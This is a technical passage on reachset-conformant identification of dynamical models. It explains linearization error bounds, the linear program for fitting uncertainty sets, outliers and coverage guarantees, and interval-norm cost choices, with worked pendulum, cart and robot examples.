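For reachset conformance, the practical gain is small, about two percentage points on new test cases, because a whole trajectory contains many uncertain inputs that together can usually compensate for the linearization error on their own. For simulation conformance, the model must reproduce each measured transition using only the uncertain inputs of a single step, which are often not enough.

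Compensation enlarged the sets of the simulation-conformant models by a factor of 1.07 at the smallest errors, rising to 1.30 at the largest. These factors are per output dimension, so for the quadrotor, which has two outputs, 1.30 means about 1.7 times the area. Without compensation, an engineer who needs only reachset conformance has no proof that the nonlinear model reaches every measurement in the identification data, and about one test case in twenty was not contained in the sets.

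### Steep functions and neural networks

For the industrial robot, the error bound was too loose to be useful. The model describes friction in each joint partly by a term proportional to tanh(20v), where v is the joint's velocity. This function rises from almost −1 to almost 1 within a narrow band around standstill, where its second derivative reaches about 308. For a deviation of 1 rad/s from standstill, the actual linearization error of tanh(20v) is 19, but the second-order bound is 154.

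Over several steps the looseness feeds on itself. The error bound at one step depends on how far the state may have deviated by then, and the compensation widens that range, which makes the next bound larger. Consider a single joint that only friction acts on, with $v_{k+1} = v_k - 0.1\tanh(20 v_k)$, starting within ±0.05 rad/s of standstill. The real range shrinks to below ±0.03 rad/s after one step. The computed half-width r follows

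$$r_{k+1} = r_k + 30.8\,r_k^2,$$

where the quadratic term contains the error bound once for the error and once for its compensation. Starting from 0.05, r grows to 0.13, 0.62, 12.6 and 4,900 in four steps, and passes 700 million in the fifth. Nothing has happened to the joint. The additive terms have become so large that the model can reach practically anything.

Lützow and colleagues encountered this problem over test cases of five steps. For the robot models identified for simulation conformance, the error bound diverged as soon as they evaluated more than one step, so they had to report the coverage of the linearized model instead. For reachset and trace conformance, they had left out uncertainty in the motor torques because including it would have made the bound diverge, but the bound still diverged in one of 50 repetitions. The bound thus restricted where they could place uncertainty,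 regardless of the true sources of error in the robot.

Lützow and colleagues did not test neural networks, but their results suggest what to expect from them. The robot's friction term has the same form as a tanh neuron with an input weight of 20. The second derivative of such a neuron grows with the square of its input weight, and in deeper networks the slopes of successive layers multiply. A network with large weights that predicts many steps ahead from its own outputs is therefore a likely candidate for divergence, even if its predictions are accurate. Smaller weights and shorter horizons should reduce this risk.

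ConfID's published theory does not cover ReLU networks, because it assumes that f and g are twice continuously differentiable and ReLU does not have even a first derivative at zero. A smooth approximation of ReLU satisfies the assumption, but its second derivative grows as the approximation gets closer to ReLU, which is the same problem that arises with friction.

There may be a way around this, since the cancelling argument in Theorem 1 needs only a valid bound on the linearization error, not a second derivative. For a single ReLU neuron whose input is $\bar{z}$ on the reference trajectory and can deviate from that value by at most r, a tight bound is $\max(0,\, r - |\bar{z}|)$. This bound is zero as long as the input cannot change sign, and after that it grows linearly in r rather than quadratically.

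An engineer can also drop the nonlinear network after identification and check safety with the linearized sets $\bar{\mathcal{Y}}_k$, as zono-conformal prediction does for a single step. Lützow and colleagues mention this option for their models. The linearized sets contain the measurements by construction and need no error bound, so a steep activation function cannot make them diverge in this way. However, the network must be differentiable at every point of the reference trajectory, which a ReLU network is unless some neuron's input is exactly zero.

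## Fitting the uncertainty sets with a linear program

Once an engineer has chosen a nominal model and generator templates, only the scaling factors α are unknown. They should make the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every measurement inside:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{eval}}} \sum_{k} \mathrm{size}\big(\bar{\mathcal{Y}}_k^{(m)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k^{(m)}(S_T) \in \bar{\mathcal{Y}}_k^{(m)} \;\text{ for every step } k \text{ and every } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

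The sets are those of the linearized model, and the additive error terms from the previous section extend the result to the nonlinear model. The linear program sums its objective over a separate group of planned test cases, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{eval}}$, because the coverage guarantee requires an objective that does not depend on the identification data. Nobody has to run these test cases, since the size of a set depends only on the reference trajectory and α. Lützow and colleagues used ten test cases.

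When size is measured by the interval norm, the objective is a weighted sum γα whose weights γ are known before the optimization starts. The constraint that the measurement lies in the zonotope still has to be rewritten as a linear condition on α.

### From membership to linear constraints

Take a single measurement and subtract the reference output $\bar{y}_k$. The measurement lies in the set exactly when there are multipliers λ between −1 and 1 such that

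$$y_k - \bar{y}_k = \bar{C}_k G_x\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_x)\,\lambda_x + \sum_{i=0}^{k} \bar{D}_{k,i}\, G_u\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_u)\,\lambda_{u,i}.$$

The equation multiplies two unknowns, α and λ, so it cannot be a constraint in a linear program. Substituting β = diag(α)λ makes it linear in β. Since α is never negative, the condition |λ| ≤ 1 becomes |β| ≤ α, which is also linear because it means β ≤ α and −β ≤ α. The two versions are equivalent, since dividing β by a scaling factor recovers λ where that factor is positive, and where it is zero, β must also be zero and any allowed λ works.

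*Scalable Reachset-Conformant Identification of Linear Systems* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) derives these constraints for linear models whose matrices may change over time. ConfID applies them to linearizations of nonlinear models.

For one measurement, the new variables β give a possible explanation of why the output deviated from the prediction, for example 0.2 from a disturbance and 0.1 from sensor noise. Each measurement has its own explanation, but all of them share the same α, which must be at least as large as the largest deviation in any explanation. The linear program therefore finds a set of explanations that keeps the largest deviations small overall.

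### The program and the algorithm

The full program for reachset conformance is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\quad & \gamma\,\alpha \\
\text{subject to}\quad & y_k^{(m)} - \bar{y}_k^{(m)} = \bar{C}_k^{(m)} G_x\,\beta_{x,k}^{(m)} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} \bar{D}_{k,i}^{(m)} G_u\,\beta_{u,k,i}^{(m)}, \\
& |\beta_{x,k}^{(m)}| \le \alpha_x, \qquad |\beta_{u,k,i}^{(m)}| \le \alpha_u, \qquad \alpha \ge 0,
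\end{aligned}
$$

for every step k and every test case m in $\mathcal{M}$. The whole identification runs as follows:

1. Choose the nominal model, the generator templates, the recorded test cases and the evaluation test cases.
2. Simulate the nominal model for each test case to get its reference trajectory.
3. Compute the Jacobians along each trajectory and multiply them into the propagation matrices.
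4. Compute the weights γ from the propagation matrices of the evaluation test cases.
5. Solve the linear program for α and β, and discard β.
6. For a nonlinear model, compute the additive error sets that compensate for the linearization.

Standard solvers find the global optimum of a linear program, so the result does not depend on a starting guess. However, the optimal solution may not be unique. Suppose an engineer records only step 0 of each test case and allows both an uncertain initial position and noise on the measured position. Both have the same effect on the output, so any split between them gives the same objective value. The coverage guarantee requires a unique solution, so Lützow and colleagues break such ties by randomly changing the weights γ by about one part in ten thousand.

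ConfID centers every uncertainty set at zero. Earlier programs, including the one by Lützow and Althoff, solve for the centers as well as the scaling factors. The problem stays linear because no center is multiplied by a scaling factor. A free center corrects for a biased nominal model, as shifting the prediction did in the previous section, but it adds unknowns to the program. For example, *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) lists the torque disturbances that a model of a six-joint robot arm needs to enclose its recordings. For the second joint they range from −2.3 to 7.2 newton metres, and an interval centered at zero would have to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain them.

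### An example by hand

Consider a system with one state, one disturbance and one noise term,

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = x_k + v_k,$$

whose initial state is known exactly. The disturbance w lies within ±$\alpha_w$ and the noise v within ±$\alpha_v$. In the recordings, the largest output deviations are 0.1 at step 0, 0.25 at step 1 and 0.4 at step 2.

At step 0, only noise can explain a deviation. By step 1, one disturbance has acted. By step 2, a second one has been added and the first has shrunk by half. The half-widths of the three sets are therefore

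$$\alpha_v, \qquad \alpha_v + \alpha_w, \qquad \alpha_v + 1.5\,\alpha_w.$$

The linear program minimizes the sum of the half-widths, $3\alpha_v + 2.5\alpha_w$, and each half-width must be at least as large as the deviation at its step. Step 0 requires $\alpha_v \ge 0.1$. With $\alpha_v = 0.1$, step 1 requires $\alpha_w \ge 0.15$ and step 2 requires $\alpha_w \ge 0.2$. So $\alpha_w = 0.2$, the half-widths are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and their sum is 0.8.

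Allowing more noise would increase the objective. Raising $\alpha_v$ by 0.03 would allow $\alpha_w$ to fall by 0.02, because the disturbance has a weight of 1.5 at step 2. The larger $\alpha_v$ would add 0.09 to the objective and the smaller $\alpha_w$ would subtract only 0.05, for a net increase of 0.04.

The set at step 1 is unavoidably wider than its data require, 0.3 instead of 0.25, because a disturbance large enough to explain the deviation at step 2 is also allowed at step 1. The measurement of 0.25 therefore does not affect the result. Explaining the deviation of 0.4 requires the maximum disturbance of 0.2 at both steps, the first of which is halved, plus the maximum noise of 0.1.

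### When no scaling factors fit

Only the equations can make the program infeasible, because α can always be made large enough to satisfy |β| ≤ α. The equations have a solution for every possible data set exactly when the matrix that multiplies β has full row rank. For reachset conformance, this means that the generators must together span the output space at every step.

Suppose a model has two outputs but only one generator, (1, 1). Its reachable set is a diagonal line segment, and a measured deviation of (0.2, 0.1) lies off the line, however long the segment is. With a second generator, (1, 0), the set can contain this deviation. Similarly, if only the torque of the pendulum is uncertain, any deviation of the angle at step 0 or 1 lies outside the reachable set, because the torque needs two steps to affect the angle. Sensor noise enters every output directly, so a noise generator for each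 output is always sufficient. In the robot model from the previous section, all twelve disturbances share a single generator, but the six joints have separate noise generators, which guarantee a solution.

Noise doesn't help as much with simulation conformance, which also requires the model to reproduce the measured states. Without the kick $w_k$, the pendulum's next angle is exactly $\theta_k + \Delta t\,\omega_k$. A single recorded pair of states that violates this equation makes the program infeasible, and the template then needs a generator that acts on the angle.

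*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) gives a test for templates that lack full rank. The test projects each measured deviation onto the space spanned by the generators and checks whether the projection changes it. If no deviation changes, the template can explain these recordings, though it may not explain future ones.

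Even when the generators have full rank, the fitted set can be too large to be useful. The generators (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) span the plane, but explaining a deviation of (0, 0.1) takes −10 times the first plus 10 times the second. To cover a deviation of 0.1, the set then extends about 20 units in each direction along both axes. An engineer who finds very large scaling factors should therefore check for nearly parallel generators before blaming the data.

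When the nominal model is at fault, the optimal cost is a good way to compare candidates. Liu and colleagues compared models this way for a six-joint robot arm. Their simplest model described each joint only by its position and velocity. Adding both a communication delay of one sampling step in each direction and the filter that estimates the joint velocities cut the cost by a factor of about ten to sixteen, depending on the joint. Either addition alone achieved most of this reduction. The linear program was also feasible for the simplest model, but only by treating predictable behaviour as random disturbance.

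Older set-membership methods can fail for a different reason. They look for model parameters that are consistent with the data under error bounds the engineer must supply in advance, and if the bounds are too tight, no such parameters exist. Liu and colleagues report that this happened frequently in earlier work on real robot arms, where researchers had to raise the bounds by hand. Reachset-conformant identification solves for the bounds, so they cannot be too tight for the recordings.

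### Halfspaces or generators

The calculation by hand did not need β. In one dimension, a symmetric set contains a measurement exactly when its half-width is at least as large as the deviation, so a comparison replaced the search for multipliers. Liu and colleagues use the same idea in higher dimensions. They describe the zonotope by its halfspaces, one for each face. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to a face and $g_i$ are the propagated template generators, the condition for that face, with all sets centered at zero, is

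$$\max_{m}\; n^\top\big(y_k^{(m)} - \bar{y}_k^{(m)}\big) \;\le\; \sum_i |n^\top g_i|\,\alpha_i.$$

This constraint is linear in α because lengthening the generators moves a face outwards without tilting it. The directions n depend only on the template, and a program can compute them before solving for α. Only the measurement that reaches furthest in direction n matters on the left-hand side, so the number of constraints does not grow with the number of test cases.

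The halfspace formulation suits systems with few outputs and many recordings. Althoff extended the linear program to uncertain initial states and applied it to pedestrians recorded on a street in Zurich. The model treats their acceleration as a disturbance, with a template of 20 generators that approximates a circle. Because positions have two coordinates, a zonotope of positions has at most twice as many halfspaces as generators.

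The number of halfspaces grows rapidly with the number of outputs. In six dimensions, 20 generators can produce 31,008 halfspaces (see the first section). Even a small example reaches this size. Suppose two vehicles follow a leader, and each has three measured states and one uncertain input. At the eighth time step, the set has six generators from the initial state and two from the inputs at each of the seven earlier steps, for a total of 20.

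The generator form avoids the halfspaces but needs new auxiliary variables β for every measurement. Lützow and Althoff compared how the two programs grow with the number of time steps $n_k$, test cases $n_m$ and outputs $n_y$, assuming that the numbers of states, inputs and template generators grow in proportion to $n_y$.

| | Halfspace form | Generator form |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | proportional to $n_y$ | proportional to $n_k^2\, n_m\, n_y$ |
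| Equations | none | proportional to $n_k\, n_m\, n_y$ |
| Inequalities | up to order $n_k^{\,n_y}$ | proportional to $n_k^2\, n_m\, n_y$ |

Lützow and Althoff also timed both programs on simulated platoons of different lengths. Both returned identical scaling factors. Extra test cases barely slowed the halfspace form, but it was practical only for few outputs and short horizons. The generator form handled many outputs and long horizons, but slowed down as the number of test cases grew. They do not consider this slowdown a serious drawback, because usually only a few test cases determine the result. If a selection method finds those beforehand, the program can ignore the rest.

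In one of these experiments, they identified a two-vehicle platoon from 20 test cases of eight steps. The resulting sets also enclosed 100 new test cases of 20 steps in the two output dimensions plotted. The conditions were favourable, however, because the simulated system had exactly the model's dynamics and the template could represent its uncertainty.

For nonlinear models, the halfspace form also loses its main advantage. Each test case has its own reference trajectory and therefore its own Jacobians, so the directions of the faces differ between test cases. A single comparison with the furthest measurement is no longer possible, and the number of constraints grows with the number of test cases.

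### Why the stricter program is faster

Lützow and colleagues timed the generator form for all three conformance relations on an Apple M5 Pro processor. The table gives average times in seconds over 20 random data sets.

| System | Test cases | Steps | Reachset | Trace | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 20 | 1.66 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
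| Pendulum | 100 | 50 | 15 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum | 400 | 10 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Quadrotor | 200 | 10 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Quadrotor | 200 | 20 | 98 | 4.83 | 1.22 |
| Robot | 200 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 2.60 |
| Robot | 200 | 20 | 8.15 | 3.85 | 11 |

Trace conformance is the stricter requirement, yet its program is faster than the one for reachset conformance in every row. The reason is the number of explanations. Reachset conformance allows a different explanation for each time step, so the program needs a separate copy of the whole history for every step. The explanation for step k involves the initial state and k + 1 inputs. With $\nu_x$ generators for the initial state and $\nu_u$ for the inputs, one test case needs

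$$\sum_{k=0}^{n_k-1}\big(\nu_x + (k+1)\,\nu_u\big) = n_k\,\nu_x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_k(n_k+1)\,\nu_u$$

auxiliary variables, which grows with the square of the horizon. Trace conformance requires one explanation that fits all steps at once, so a single copy of the history is enough, with $\nu_x + n_k\nu_u$ variables. For the pendulum, with two and three generators, a test case of 10 steps needs 185 variables for reachset conformance and 32 for trace conformance. At 50 steps, the numbers are 3,925 and 152.

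Computing time depends on more than the number of variables. For the quadrotor, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of variables in the reachset program by 3.6 but the average time by 15. The times also varied between data sets, with a standard deviation of 109 seconds around the average of 98.

Lützow and colleagues suggest reducing the number of generators by replacing each zonotope with a simpler one that fits inside it. Any measurement in the simpler zonotope also lies in the original, so conformance would still hold, but the scaling factors would presumably be somewhat larger.

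Explaining a whole run with a single sequence of disturbances and noise can require larger sets. In the scalar example, suppose the three deviations come from one run and are 0.1, −0.25 and 0.4, in that order. The signs do not affect the reachset program, because its sets are symmetric, so it returns $\alpha_v = 0.1$ and $\alpha_w = 0.2$ as before. But that model cannot produce this run. To reach 0.4 at step 2, the first disturbance must be 0.2. The noise at step 1 would then have to be −0.45 to give an output of −0.25, and its magnitude is limited to 0.1. The trace program gives $\alpha_v = 0.31$ and $\alpha_w = 0.06$. The half-widths become 0.31, 0.37 and 0.40, and the objective rises from 0.8 to 1.08.

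The difference was much smaller in the experiments, where the trace-conformant quadrotor models had sets only 1% larger per output dimension than the reachset-conformant ones. On new test cases for the pendulum and the quadrotor, the trace-conformant models reproduced 97 to 98% of the complete output sequences, while the reachset-conformant models reproduced none. The trace program for the quadrotor also took 5 seconds to solve, compared with 98 for the reachset program. Since trace conformance implies reachset conformance, an engineer who needs only the weaker relation may still do better to solve the trace program, at least for long horizons.

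### Outliers

All of these programs require the sets to contain every measurement. The halfspace form shows that the bound in each direction depends only on the furthest measurement. A single faulty reading can therefore determine a bound, whereas averaging it with thousands of good readings would dilute its effect.

Suppose a faulty sensor in the scalar example reports a deviation of 0.5 at step 0 instead of 0.1. Only noise can explain it, so $\alpha_v$ rises to 0.5. That much noise also explains the other measurements, so $\alpha_w$ falls to zero and all three half-widths become 0.5. The bad reading enlarges every set and removes the disturbance from the model. If the sensor instead reports a deviation of 1.0 at step 2, $\alpha_w$ rises to 0.6 and the half-widths become 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. The set at step 1 more than doubles, although no measurement at that step has changed. Because all test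 cases share the same scaling factors, the sets grow for every future plan.

Only a support test case, one whose removal would change the scaling factors, can have enlarged the sets. Under the usual assumptions, there are no more support test cases than scaling factors, so the recording responsible is fairly easy to find. For the pendulum, an engineer would have to inspect at most five recordings out of hundreds. After removing one, the engineer has to solve the program again, because another recording may become a support test case.

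Deciding what to do with that measurement is harder. Liu and colleagues mention a set-membership study of robot arms that excluded measurements far from the set of consistent parameters, and another that used outliers to detect faults in the robot. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* also presents methods for detecting outliers in the identification data. But an unusual measurement may be correct. If most carts from the first section slip by at most 0.05 m per step, the recording of the cart with the worn wheel looks like an outlier. If the engineer removes it, the fit gives the earlier model again, with which the plan of nine commands is wrongly judged safe.

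Removing recordings also weakens the coverage guarantee, by an amount that depends on how the engineer chooses them. The guarantee assumes that the recordings and future test cases come from the same distribution. An engineer can fix a rule in advance and apply it to each recording separately, for example rejecting any in which the GPS position jumps further than the car could have driven. The remaining recordings then have the same distribution as the future test cases that pass the rule, so the guarantee holds for those cases. If the guaranteed coverage is 95% and 2% of future test cases fail the rule, coverage over all test cases may be as low as 93%.

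If the engineer instead removes whichever test cases enlarge the sets most, the choice depends on all the test cases, and this argument fails. With only one scaling factor, the effect on the guarantee is still easy to calculate. Each test case requires some minimum value of α, and the program returns the largest of these n values. A new test case from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values, so the probability that it requires a larger α than the program returned is at most 1/(n + 1). If the engineer removes the r test cases that require the largest α, this probability can be as high as (r + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 test cases, removing three raises the bound from 1% to 4%. With several scaling factors, there is no single ranking and the engineer can choose among many combinations of test cases to remove, so this calculation no longer applies.

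## The interval-norm cost: what it measures and what it misses

Measurements can only rule out scaling factors that are too small, so many combinations usually remain, and the linear program returns the one with the lowest cost γα. The cost therefore determines whether a deviation is modeled as sensor noise or as a disturbance, and so how fast the model's reachable sets grow. In the scalar example, the cost was the sum of the half-widths. The interval norm extends this sum to several outputs.

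### Deriving the cost vector

The interval norm of a zonotope is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of its generator matrix:

$$\|\langle c, G\rangle\|_I = \mathbf{1}^\top |G|\,\mathbf{1} = \sum_i \sum_j |G_{ij}|.$$

Row i of G contains each generator's component in output i. The zonotope extends furthest from its center in that output when every multiplier is 1 or −1, whichever makes its term positive, so its half-width is the sum of the absolute values in the row. The interval norm adds these half-widths over all rows, which gives the sum of the half-widths of the smallest axis-aligned box around the zonotope. For the generators (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the half-widths are 3 and 2, so the norm is 5.

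A scaling factor multiplies a whole column of G. Since α is never negative, it can be taken out of the absolute value, and each column then contributes a fixed number times its α. The norm is therefore linear in α. Inserting the generators of the reachable sets and summing over time steps and evaluation test cases gives the cost vector

$$\gamma = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{eval}}} \sum_k \mu_k\, \mathbf{1}^\top \Big[\; |\bar{C}_k^{(m)} G_x| \quad \sum_{i=0}^{k} |\bar{D}_{k,i}^{(m)} G_u| \;\Big],$$

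where $\mu_k \ge 0$ is the weight of time step k. The absolute values must come before the sum over i, because disturbances at different steps vary independently. In the system $x_{k+1} = -0.5\,x_k + w_k$, the disturbance at step 0 enters the state at step 2 with a factor of −0.5 and the disturbance at step 1 with a factor of 1. If each can be ±1, the state can deviate by 1.5. Adding the factors first would give 0.5.

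Each entry of γ is the amount by which one unit of a scaling factor widens the output sets in total. For the pendulum at rest, with steps 0, 1 and 2 weighted equally, the cost is

$$2.975\,\alpha_\theta + 0.15\,\alpha_\omega + 0.0025\,\alpha_\tau + 3\,\alpha_w + 3\,\alpha_v.$$

One radian of sensor noise adds 3 to the cost, because it widens all three sets by one radian. A torque of 1 rad/s² adds only 0.0025, because it first affects the angle at step 2, and only slightly.

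A weight can even be zero. If the recordings and the evaluation test cases both ended at step 1, no torque would have had time to affect the angle. The factor $\alpha_\tau$ could then take any value without changing the cost or violating a constraint, and a safety check over more steps could produce very large sets. In that case, the engineer should remove the generator or use longer recordings.

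### Box size is not area

In the plane, the generator (1, 1) alone gives a diagonal line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square. Both sets have an interval norm of 2 because they have the same bounding box, but their areas are 0 and 4. A small unsafe set around the point (1, −1) overlaps the square but not the segment, so a safety check can give different results for the two sets.

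Suppose the template contains all three generators and the only measured deviation is (1, 1). The diagonal generator alone accounts for it at a cost of 2, as do the two axis generators together and any mixture of the two explanations. Minimizing the interval norm during fitting therefore does not favor the segment.

Lützow and colleagues therefore use the *rotated interval norm*, which measures the box in several orientations and adds the results:

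$$\|\langle c, G\rangle\|_{V_{1:n_v}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_v} \mathbf{1}^\top |V_i G|\,\mathbf{1}.$$

The matrices $V_i$ are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect the set without changing its shape. Rotating the example by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41), which has a norm of 1.41, while the rotated square has a norm of 2.83. Adding the unrotated norms gives totals of 3.41 for the segment and 4.83 for the square, so the program now returns the segment. The cost is still linear in α, because rotation only changes the fixed numbers in γ. Lützow and colleagues used eight random orthogonal matrices in their experiments on systems with several outputs.

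Adding more rotations doesn't make the norm measure area. The generator (2, 0) gives a horizontal segment with area 0, yet its rotated norm equals that of the square for every choice of rotations. In the plane, the average of the interval norm over all rotations is the perimeter divided by π, and the two sets have the same perimeter if both sides of the segment are counted. A linear cost counts each generator separately, in proportion to its length, so it can't capture area, which also depends on the angles between generators.

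The area of a zonotope in the plane is

$$4 \sum_{i<j} \alpha_i\,\alpha_j\,|\det(g_i, g_j)|,$$

so every term multiplies two unknowns. With six outputs, each term multiplies six, and 20 generators produce up to 38,760 terms. The resulting problem is not convex either. With the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give a segment with area 0, but the factors halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), give a square with area 1. A solver can therefore get stuck in a local minimum.

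Volume would also be a questionable goal for safety checks. A segment 100 m long has no area but can still reach a wall. Safety depends on how far the set extends towards the wall. The interval norm measures such extents, but only along the axes or their rotated versions. An engineer who knows that the wall lies in direction $n$ can instead use the half-width in that direction, $\sum_i |n^\top g_i|\,\alpha_i$, as the cost. This cost is also linear in the $\alpha_i$.

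### The Frobenius norm

According to Lützow and Althoff, the later extension of the linear program to uncertain initial states could also minimize the Frobenius norm of the reachable set, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. Its square is a convex quadratic function of α, so solvers can still find the global optimum. The table compares the Frobenius norm with the other costs, using the area of the axis-aligned box as a simple stand-in for volume.

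| Generators | Area | Area of the box | Interval norm | With 45° rotation added | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3.41 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.83 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.83 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), twice each | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.83 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same square, but the Frobenius norm falls from 1.41 to 1 when each generator is split into two equal halves. The norm therefore depends on the generators used to represent the zonotope as well as on the set itself.

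This matters in a dynamical model because a disturbance adds a separate generator at every step. After nine slips of up to 0.1 m each, the cart's reachable set has a half-width of 0.9 m. The Frobenius norm is 0.3 m because it adds the nine generators in quadrature, the way standard deviations of independent errors add. Dividing it by √3 gives the 17 cm standard deviation from the first section. Used as a cost, the Frobenius norm therefore understates the effect of disturbances that can act in the same direction at every step.

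### Units

The interval norm adds half-widths regardless of their units. For the research car EDGAR, it adds the half-widths of two positions, an angle and a speed. Changing one output from metres to millimetres multiplies its row of G, and therefore its weight in the cost, by 1,000.

The choice of units can change which disturbance the program returns. Suppose either of two disturbances can explain a recorded position error of 0.2 m. At the next step, one that acts on the position also widens the position set by 0.1 m, while one that acts on the steering widens the heading set by 0.05 rad. In metres and radians, the position disturbance has a cost of 0.3 and the steering disturbance has a cost of 0.25, so the program returns the steering disturbance. In metres and degrees, 0.05 rad becomes 2.9, which raises the cost of the steering disturbance to 3.1, so the program returns the position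 disturbance. Both models enclose the recordings, because changing units rescales the sets and the measurements equally.

A sensible remedy is to divide each output by the size of error that matters for the safety check, for example 0.1 m and 0.02 rad, before computing the cost. This scaling matters even more for the rotated norm, because a rotated axis mixes metres with radians. The problem doesn't arise in Lützow and colleagues' experiments, because the quadrotor's two outputs are both positions, the robot's six are all joint angles, and the pendulum has only one.

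### Time-step weights

Lützow and colleagues weighted all time steps equally. In the scalar example, equal weights gave a noise bound $\alpha_v$ of 0.1 and a disturbance bound $\alpha_w$ of 0.2, with half-widths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

An engineer who cares only about the final position might set the other weights to zero. The cost is then $\alpha_v + 1.5\,\alpha_w$, and its minimum is 0.4. The original solution reaches this minimum, as do a model with 0.4 of noise and no disturbance and every mixture of the two. The half-width can therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 at step 0, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4 at step 1. With the small random change to the weights that breaks such ties, the program would return one end of the range at random. A small positive weight on either earlier step, such as 0.01, makes it return the original solution.

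The choice between noise and disturbance matters more when the safety check looks further ahead than the recordings. Suppose the cart model also includes sensor noise, and the recordings end at step 2, with largest deviations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 m at steps 0, 1 and 2. If the cost counts only step 2, a model with 0.2 m of noise and no slip has the same cost as one with 0.1 m of slip and no noise, and both enclose every recording. At step 9, however, the noise model predicts a position between 8.8 m and 9.2 m, so the check approves the plan of nine commands, although the cart can reach 9.9 m and the wall is at 9.5 m. If the cost weights all three recorded steps equally, it is 0.3 for the slip model and 0.6 for the noise model, so the program returns the slip model.

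### Zero scaling factors

If a linear program has a unique solution, it lies at a corner of the feasible region. With d scaling factors, at least d constraints hold with equality at a corner. These can be data constraints, where a measurement has reached the limit, or constraints of the form α ≥ 0, so if fewer than d data constraints hold with equality, some scaling factors must be zero. A quadratic cost such as the squared Frobenius norm does not tend to put the optimum at a corner. In the scalar example with only the last step weighted, its single optimum has 0.14 of noise and 0.17 of disturbance.

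A factor of zero can be correct. Lützow and colleagues identified the reachset- and trace-conformant pendulum models from 200 random data sets for each of four data-set sizes, and the factor for the initial angular velocity was always zero, which is correct because the simulated pendulum always started at its planned velocity. They suggest that a template with fewer generators would have been enough. An engineer who removes generators for this reason should identify the final model from new recordings, because the coverage guarantee assumes that the template doesn't depend on the identification data.

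But a bound of zero doesn't prove that a disturbance is absent. Suppose the pendulum recordings end at step 2 and contain a single deviation, 0.005 rad at step 2, which the simulated sensor noise could have caused on its own. Explaining it by noise adds 0.015 to the cost because noise widens all three sets, while explaining it by torque adds only 0.005 because torque widens only the last one. The program therefore sets the noise bound to zero and the torque bound to 2 rad/s², which is 20 times the true value. The predicted half-width at step 9 is then 0.16 rad, compared with about 0.015 rad under the true bounds.

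The identified factors thus explain the recordings at the lowest cost for a particular cost function and horizon. For EDGAR, the zero factors for both control inputs show only that other sources could explain the recorded deviations at a lower cost. The car may still not carry out its commands exactly. To find the size of a physical disturbance, an engineer needs either a separate measurement of it or recordings in which no other source could have produced the same deviations.

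### Small disturbances or small reachable sets

The convex programs mentioned in the first section minimize the size of the uncertainty sets rather than the size of the reachable sets. A small disturbance can still produce a large reachable set if its effects accumulate.

Suppose ten-step recordings of another cart show largest deviations of 0 at step 0, 0.1 m at step 1 and 0.2 m at every later step. Minimizing the sum of the bounds gives 0.1 m of slip and no noise, whereas explaining the same data by noise alone takes 0.2 m. But slip accumulates, so the slip model's half-width grows to 0.9 m at step 9, while the noise model's stays at 0.2 m. Over all ten steps, the half-widths add up to 4.5 m for the slip model and 2 m for the noise model. The interval norm of the reachable sets is therefore smaller for the noise model, which fits these recordings better because the deviations stop growing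 after step 2.

For a system under feedback control, the relevant size may be neither of these. Liu and colleagues point out that small model errors do not necessarily lead to good robust control, nor large ones to bad control. They therefore also identify the model and the controller together, using the interval norm of a single set as the cost. Once the controlled robot's tracking error has settled, it stays inside this set, so a cost on the final set alone is reasonable here.

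Liu and colleagues frequently found that, when the robot model had too few state variables, minimizing this cost produced a controller that would have destabilized the real robot. This happened because reachset conformance does not transfer stability, and the recordings had not sufficiently excited the dynamics missing from the model. They therefore compare several models with different numbers of state variables. For each model, they run the robot with the new controller and record new data. If the reachable sets do not contain the new recordings, they add the recordings to the data and repeat the optimization.

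### What the experiments compare

None of Lützow and colleagues' experiments changes only the cost. They do check the rotated norm against volume indirectly, because they minimized the norm but measured the resulting sets by approximate volume. Their comparison method puts the smallest axis-aligned box around the prediction errors. For trace conformance, its sets were on average 1.30 times as large per output dimension as the norm-minimizing sets for the quadrotor, or about 1.7 times the area, and 1.10 times as large for the industrial robot. But the box method differs in more than its cost, because it also ignores where errors enter the system and bounds each step's output error separately.

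### Why a poor cost cannot break containment

The cost only chooses among scaling factors that satisfy the constraints, and the constraints alone ensure that the sets contain every measurement in the identification data. Lützow and colleagues therefore write that omitting a term from the cost can make a model "suboptimal but never nonconformant". The examples in this section are consistent with this. The noise model that cleared the cart's nine-command plan encloses every recording and fails only after the last recorded step.

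ConfID relies on this when it leaves the linearization error out of the cost. The bound on that error depends nonlinearly on α, so including it would make the program nonlinear. Lützow and colleagues justify the omission by noting that the cost pushes the scaling factors towards zero and that smaller factors give smaller error bounds. The bound does shrink if some factors shrink and none grow, but the program often reduces one factor by raising another, and the two may affect the bound very differently. In the pendulum, for example, sensor noise enters the output linearly and causes no linearization error, while a deviation of the angle passes through a sine and does cause one. Two models with the same linear cost can therefore need different amounts of compensation.

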